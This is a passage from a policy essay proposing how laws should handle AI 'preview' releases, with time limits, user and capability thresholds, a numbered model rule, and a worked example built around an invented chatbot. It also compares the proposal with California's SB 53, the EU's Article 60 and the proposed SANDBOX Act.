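Safety duties should start when people get access to a model, whatever the developer calls the release, as Google's "experimental" label shows. But outside testers also need access, and an exclusion for them can become a new loophole, as California's "primary purpose" test might. A rule can avoid this by counting testers as users and requiring little of the developer while the model has few users.

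The exemption should also end automatically on a set date. Gersen favours greater use of temporary statutes for newly recognised risks. For previews, the exemption should be temporary and the safety duty permanent, so that the duty applies again if officials do nothing.

An extension clause can undo an exemption's end date. According to Asia Economy's *'Regulatory Sandbox' Temporary Approval Introduced... Preventing Business Suspension Even After Expiration*, South Korea lets some sandbox firms continue past their end date until the government has finished revising the law. Lim, in *Extension of Regulatory Exemptions for Mobile Electronic Notifications*, reports such extensions for a service that delivers official notices to phones and another that compares offers for scrap cars. The exemption never ends if the law is never revised, though it seems unfair to shut down a safe service because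 the legislature is slow.

The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a guide for regulators, includes a sample clause that extends a test if someone challenges its licence in court, so a lawsuit meant to stop a test could prolong it.

A rule should also forbid backdated extensions, because a developer that expected one might keep a preview running after its exemption expired. Bloomberg Government's *Expired Tax Breaks Spur Corporate Push for Retroactive Fixes* (2026) reports that Congress has regularly let tax breaks lapse for a year or more and then restored them from the date they lapsed.

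The number of renewals also needs a limit, or each one will make the next look routine. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* recommends requiring a vote for each renewal and avoiding automatic extensions. That is sensible, although the evidence for the benefits of sunset laws is weaker than the think tank's main estimate suggests. It found that laws with end dates raised income per person by about 27 per cent within ten years, but the effect shrinks considerably in stricter comparisons. A developer can still evade a limit on renewals by launching a nearly identical product as a new preview.

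### Limits on users and capability

An end date is hard to enforce once millions of people depend on the exemption. Australian regulations normally expire after ten years, but in 2016 the government exempted its migration regulations from this rule. It later argued that replacing them would cause uncertainty for millions of visa holders. The lawyer Stephen Argument replies in *Is ‘Sunsetting’ Limping Off into the Sunset* that many agencies could make similar excuses. The government promised a review every ten years instead of an expiry date, but did not require officials to publish the results.

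A limit on users keeps a preview small enough to stop. The OECD advises regulators to start with narrow limits and relax them as a test proves safe. A very popular product, however, may outgrow the exemption almost immediately. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, so under such a limit OpenAI would have needed either a waiting list or full compliance at launch.

Counting users also misses models that are dangerous even with few users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, but the model could break into widely used software. A rule therefore needs a separate limit on capability. The tests for that limit may underestimate the model, so outsiders should be able to check them.

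### Evidence, updates and withdrawal

A developer should have to submit its evidence before the regulator decides on renewal, but that evidence can still be one-sided. When French police tested body cameras during identity checks, the evaluation used feedback only from officers who had volunteered, and none from the people they stopped. *Développer et améliorer les expérimentations pour des politiques publiques plus efficaces*, from France's Council of State, contrasts this with a trial that randomly assigned 40,000 job seekers to public or private support and so could show which worked better. An AI developer could similarly assign some users at random to its previous model and compare the rates of harmful answers.

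The OECD recommends that a test be evaluated by a body senior to the authority that licensed it. That would also reduce the risk of the cheerleading Allen describes.

A public register lets outsiders see when a preview should end, but it also needs to record what happened afterwards. The Conseil d'État counted 116 legal experiments completed from 2003 to 2019. The authorities had extended 28 of them to the whole country and abandoned 23, but the Conseil could not establish the outcome of the other 65.

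A major update should lead to fresh tests. To avoid the problems in Upstart's case, the regulator should agree on the tests in advance and compare each update with the version the developer first registered.

Finally, the developer needs a plan for withdrawing the product. The OECD advises regulators not to open a sandbox until they know whether the law allows each possible ending. A long wind-down could become another extension, so the plan should be to stop new sign-ups and give existing users a short, fixed time to leave.

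### A model rule for AI previews

The rule below is an illustration, and its numbers are starting points. The "ordinary rules" here are the duties to publish a full safety report and to pass an independent audit.

1. A preview starts when anyone outside the company gets access to the model, including testers. Its name and price do not matter.
2. Before the preview starts, the company tests the model for severe risks and registers the preview. The entry gives the end date, the test results and the question the company wants to answer. The regulator publishes it within 30 days, and later adds how the preview ended.
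3. The company may postpone the full safety report until the preview has 10,000 users, and the audit until it has one million. Both are due within six months, even if the preview stays small.
4. If the tests show that the model could give serious help with a mass-casualty attack or a major cyberattack, the report and audit are due before anyone except the auditors gets access.
5. A company that reaches a user limit without the required document must stop admitting users. A company that reaches the end date without both must withdraw the model.
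6. The regulator may extend the end date once, by three months. The company must apply by the end of month four and show what it has learned and what it still needs to test. If the regulator does not answer, the original date applies. No extension can be backdated.
7. Before any major update, the company repeats the tests and corrects its published documents. The update does not change the end date. An update is major if it adds a new power, such as controlling a user's computer, or moves a test result beyond an agreed margin from the first registered version.
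8. All products based on the same model, or on versions derived from it, count as one preview. Users whom the company moves from another preview count from the first day.
9. The company must always report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, describe its risks honestly and be able to shut it down.
10. If the company withdraws the model, existing users have 30 days to move their work elsewhere, unless continued access would be dangerous.
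11. If staff use an unreleased model for ordinary work, the company tells the regulator within 30 days and sends it a risk assessment every three months.

### From 500 testers to 40 million users

Larch is an invented chatbot that opens to testers on 1 January. It has 500 users at the end of month one, 200,000 at the end of month three and 40 million at the end of month seven. The company releases a major update on 20 May. The table is based on three assumptions: the number of users grows at a constant percentage rate between those figures, Larch has no dangerous capabilities under clause 4, and the documents are ready on time.

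| Date | Users | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January | None | Test for severe risks and register the preview |
| 31 January | 500 | Report any serious incidents, as throughout the preview |
| About 1 March | 10,000 | Publish the full safety report before admitting more users |
| 31 March | 200,000 | No new duty |
| 30 April | About 740,000 | Last day to request an extension |
| About 7 May | 1 million | Pass the audit before admitting more users |
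| 20 May | About 1.8 million | Repeat the tests and correct the documents before releasing the update |
| 30 June | About 10 million | Original end date, which no longer matters because Larch already complies |
| 31 July | 40 million | Ordinary rules continue |

Larch becomes subject to the ordinary rules in early May, almost three months before it reaches 40 million users. If the rule had depended on general availability, the company could have kept calling Larch a "preview" and postponed both documents past July.

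If the audit were not ready until 10 June, the company would have to put new users on a waiting list for about five weeks, but the first million could keep using Larch. If the company instead stopped at 900,000 users, it could postpone the audit until 30 June.

The audit in early May would cover a version the company was about to replace, so it would make sense for the auditor to test the update at the same time.

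Renaming the product "Larch Studio" in April would change nothing, because the register follows the model. Splitting it into "Larch Home" and "Larch Work" wouldn't help either, because the two products would together reach the one-million limit at 500,000 users each. Without clause 8, each could grow to a million users before its audit was due.

The company could also train a new model and offer it as a separate preview. That preview would have its own end date, but if the company moved Larch's 40 million users to it, both documents would be due before the switch. This would discourage companies from moving users from one preview to the next, as Google did when it redirected developers from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requirement would not cover a company that trains several small models and recruits separate users for each.

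### Duties that should never be suspended

Incident reporting has to continue during a preview because finding unexpected faults is a main reason for running one. Reporting also takes little effort if nothing goes wrong. The OECD advises more detailed monitoring at earlier stages of testing, so postponing safety information until a product is finished would go against its advice.

Testing for severe risks has to come before access, since a later report cannot undo a serious attack. Protection against theft also has to come first, because a company cannot recall a stolen model. Honest descriptions of the model matter more during a preview than afterwards, because users have less independent information. The company also has to be able to shut down the model in order to comply with an end date.

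Ordinary laws on privacy, discrimination and liability should also continue to apply. The model rule postpones two documents, and a preview can serve its purpose without requiring users to give up claims for compensation.

### Comparison with recent laws and proposals

| | What starts the duty or exemption | Longest exemption | Limit on users | If the authority does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
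| California's SB 53 | Outside access, unless mainly for evaluation | No limit for evaluation | None | No approval needed |
| EU tests under Article 60 | An approved test | One year | None | The test may start, if national law allows |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | A waiver | Ten years | None | The agency is presumed not to object |
| Model rule | Any outside access | Nine months | 10,000, then one million | The exemption ends on its original date |

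The model rule is stricter than the others on time and users. Its drawback is clearest for a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Under clause 4, Anthropic would have needed a report and an audit before giving its partners access, which could have delayed their repairs to vulnerable software. A regulator might reasonably allow a short exception for named defenders.

Brookings' *Experimenting with experimentation* offers model bills that would instead let legislators test technology rules for fixed periods and collect data on the costs and benefits. A legislature could combine the two approaches, for instance by adopting the user limits above for three years and comparing incidents before and after, as long as the basic safety duties did not expire with the trial.

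### Would fixed dates cut off useful tests?

Some tests need more than nine months. The OECD reports that sandbox tests last from eight weeks to several years, with longer periods for less mature technologies such as self-driving vehicles. A rule for driverless trucks would need a later end date than one for chatbots.

Six months seems long enough for language models. Google made three of its Gemini models generally available within three months of their first release. Others stayed in preview much longer, but a long preview doesn't have to delay the safety documents.

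A test can also continue after its exemption ends. A developer that has published its report and passed its audit can keep studying the product for years. The expiry date would stop only tests whose developers could not or would not meet the ordinary rules. Losing some useful tests this way is an accepted drawback of the rule.

### Would developers keep their tests inside the company?

If outside access brings new duties, a developer may let its own staff use a model for longer before giving anyone else access. That would be a loss. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies often make meaningful improvements when the public finds problems, and that internal use doesn't get this scrutiny. It describes internal deployment as "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it", because companies use their best systems to develop the next ones.

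The model rule reduces the incentive to keep a model in-house. A company that invites 500 testers needs only a register entry and risk tests, which a careful company would run anyway. A company that keeps the model in-house is still regulated, because clause 11 requires regular risk assessments once staff use the model for ordinary work.

Existing laws may already provide a basis for this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which proposes an early framework for governing internal use, found that "deploy" could usually mean more than a public or commercial release. SB 53 is harder to read that way because its definition of the term requires third-party access.

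Clause 11 gives information to the regulator but not to the public, and it does not replace outside testers. Some companies would probably still delay outside access. The regulator could watch for this by publishing how many unreleased models companies were using and for how long, without naming them.

### Would small developers pay more?

A small developer would pay more per user for the report and audit. If the two together cost $300,000, an invented figure, that would be $600 per user for a product with 500 users and 30 cents per user for one with a million. The model rule helps by postponing both costs while a preview is small. A developer with 5,000 users would have six months to decide whether the product was worth the expense, and could withdraw it without paying for either document.

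Small companies can benefit from temporary relief. Asia Economy reports that in one channel of South Korea's sandbox, small and medium-sized firms and start-ups received 72 per cent of the approvals and large companies received 16 per cent. But these figures cover only successful applicants, so they do not show how many small firms found the process too expensive.

The hardest case is a small company whose free product suddenly becomes popular, because it might reach a million users before it can afford an audit. A government could subsidise the audit or offer shared testing facilities. It should not treat the company's small size as a reason to waive the audit, since a fault in the model could harm a million people whatever the size of its developer.
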